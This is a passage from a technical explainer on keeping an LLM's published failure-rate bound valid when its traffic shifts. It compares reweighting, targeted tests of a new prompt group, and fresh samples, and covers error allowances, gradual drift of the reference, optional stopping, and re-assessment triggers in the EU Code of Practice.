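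Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the outcome. For a failure rate, only failures then count, so the formula divides zero by zero if the test found none. Reweighting can use only failures that the test produced, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* warns that the estimate is very noisy when a few of them have most of the total weight.

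After a test with no failures, the developer should therefore rescale the bound itself. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) does this for software, using changes in how often each segment of code runs. Bishop and Povyakalo's later rule can be used for prompt groups, but not for group D, which has no tests.

### Testing only the group that moved

The developer can keep the old results and test only group D. This assumes that the system behaves as before on the old groups and that the mix of prompts within them has not become riskier. The new prompts should be a random sample of group D's traffic, because a few invented examples would not represent it.

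Suppose the developer wants group D to add at most 0.00002 to the bound. Since the group makes up 0.5% of traffic, its failure rate must be at most

0.00002 / 0.005 = 0.004

The final bound combines a limit for the old groups with a limit for group D, and either could be wrong. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for each. The number of clean tests needed from group D is then

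ln(0.025) / ln(1 − 0.004) ≈ 920

The stricter allowance also raises the limit for the old groups, from 0.0001 to ln(40)/30,000, or 0.000123. Weighting each part by its share gives

0.995 × 0.000123 + 0.005 × 0.004 ≈ 0.00014

This is below 0.00015, so the developer can restore the claim.

A single failure in the 920 tests would change the result, because the upper limit on group D's failure rate would be about 0.0061 and the total would be about 0.000153, which is slightly too high. A group as risky as group C would pass all 920 tests only about 1% of the time.

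Bishop and Povyakalo's rule requires far fewer tests. As calculated earlier, 150 clean tests of a new group this size are enough to restore the bound of 0.0001. The rule is based on the probability of the whole clean record, old and new together, so it needs only one 5% allowance. The split calculation is looser because it allows both parts to be at their upper limits at the same time.

However, 150 clean tests show only that group D's failure rate is below about 2%. A group as risky as group C would pass all 150 nearly half the time. The overall bound would still be valid because group D is small, but it would be a poor guide to the risk for people in that group. If group D consists of teenagers asking about self-harm, for example, 920 tests would be much better than 150.

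### Drawing a fresh sample

The third method is to test the system on a new random sample of current traffic, for instance by replaying recent conversations. The developer doesn't need to identify the groups that changed or assume that behaviour has stayed the same. The sample also includes changes within groups and small groups that nobody has noticed. The sample only has to represent the traffic that the bound will cover. If the mix keeps changing during a month of testing, the bound will already be somewhat out of date when the developer reports it.

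The table compares the methods for group D, assuming that all new tests are clean.

| Method | New tests | Bound on current traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting alone | 0 | 0.0051 |
| Testing group D, with one allowance for the whole record | 150 | 0.0001 |
| Testing group D, with the allowance split | 920 | 0.00014 |
| Fresh sample | 30,000 | 0.0001 |

A fresh sample would need about 21,000 tests with no failures to match the split calculation's bound of 0.00014, which is about 33 times as many tests as the split calculation needs.

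A fresh sample is also likely to produce failures. If the true failure rate is still 0.0000628, as it was at release, 30,000 responses would contain about two failures on average. Two failures would double the upper limit to 0.00021, even though the system had become no worse. The original sample contained no failures by luck, and the other two methods rely on that result again.

It seems sensible to run targeted tests on a clearly identified new group, and to draw a fresh sample after a model update, an unexplained change, or several small changes in succession.

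### Error allowances over a product's life

If a developer publishes 20 bounds over a product's life, each at 95% confidence and from independent tests, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 64%.

To keep that chance within 5%, the developer can divide the 5% equally among the bounds, giving each 0.25%. A claim of 0.0001 then takes about 60,000 clean tests each time instead of 30,000. A limit that the developer reuses unchanged, such as the one for the old groups above, counts toward the 5% only once.

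*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies a similar problem, in which a company keeps proposing updates to medical software. One of its policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Each test uses part of this allowance, and the company gets that part back when the test leaves the window. Without a window, the allowance would only shrink, and even good updates would become very hard to approve.

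With a one-year window and four re-evaluations a year, a developer could allow a 1.25% chance of error for each re-evaluation, which takes about 44,000 clean tests per bound. This limits the chance of an error in any one year, which is probably enough for a product whose model changes every few months.

### Resetting the reference

After a new test, the monitor should compare traffic with the distribution that the new bound covers. If the developer keeps the old reference, group D will still set off alarms even though the new tests cover it. If the new test used a fresh sample, its prompts become the reference. If it was targeted, the developer can combine the old reference prompts with prompts from group D, weighted by current shares, and recalculate the alarm thresholds.

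If the developer decides that the old claim still holds and runs no new tests, the reference should stay unchanged. Suppose group C's share of traffic grows by half a percentage point every quarter. Each increase could raise the failure rate by about 0.00003, which is within the headroom, so a developer who resets the reference each time will never see a reason to act. After a year, the group's share will be 3% and the true failure rate will be about 0.00016, above the claimed limit. With a fixed reference, the total increase in the failure rate exceeds the headroom in the second quarter.

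The tolerance should also stay fixed when the reference moves. Feng and colleagues simulated a policy that compared each software update only with the latest approved version and allowed it to be slightly worse. Each update lost a little on one measure of accuracy and gained less on the other, and by the end both measures were well below the original's. In drug trials, this gradual decline is called "bio-creep". Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version largely prevented it. Similarly, a developer who allows each new bound to exceed the last by 0.00005 could go from 0.0001 to 0.0006 in ten re-evaluations without breaking the rule.

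### Stopping at the first good result

A developer under pressure to restore a claim may keep testing until a result looks good. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.0001. A single run of 30,000 tests then has a 5% chance of producing no failures. A developer who tries up to five separate runs, and reports only a run with no failures, has a 23% chance of having one to report.

Extending a single run causes a milder version of the problem. If one failure occurs, the developer can continue to about 47,400 tests, where one failure again gives an upper limit of 0.0001. After a second failure, the required total rises to about 63,000. Allowing one extension raises the chance of an unjustified pass from 5% to 7.6%, and allowing two raises it to 9.4%.

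To avoid this, the developer can fix the number of tests in advance and report the result whatever it is. To keep the number of tests flexible, the developer can use a confidence sequence instead, but this requires more tests.

Earlier test results no longer count once the fault behind a failure is fixed. Bishop and Povyakalo note that when a nuclear protection system fails a test, engineers have to correct the software and start testing from scratch. A language model also has to be tested from scratch after retraining, with new prompts, because the developer may have used the old ones to make the correction.

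### Rules that require a new assessment

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, requires a company that has signed the Code to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined" (Measure 7.6). One listed example is a model whose "use and/or integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially".

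The chapter does not define "materially" or give a share of traffic, a measure of drift or a rise in the failure rate that would trigger re-evaluation. It also gives no fixed deadline for responding to a change in use, only "a reasonable amount of time".

The update involves a full risk assessment, but the company does not have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which appears to allow targeted tests. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, even if its users have, but a material change in use still triggers an update.

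A company can supply the missing number itself. Measure 7.2 requires the report to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and if any of them occurs, that is another ground for an update. In the running example, the developer could write that the justification no longer holds if group C exceeds 1.8% of traffic. The chapter also requires monitoring after release, such as privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, to help decide whether an update is necessary.

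The chapter covers only the most advanced models and only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to many ordinary failure-rate claims. Following it is also optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. The Commission has been able to enforce that law since August 2026.

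OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Code and a Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to update a model's report if the model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk, and it commits to considering an update at least every six months. Blockport's summary gives no number for these triggers either, and does not mention a change in what users ask.

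Older safety rules differ in whether they tie the original test to the software or to its inputs. According to Feng and colleagues, as of 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration approved fixed versions of medical software and required a separate review for each update, so changes to the software triggered reassessment. The international safety standard IEC 61508, as Bishop and Povyakalo summarise it, assumes for statistical testing that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in operation, which, taken literally, allows no drift.
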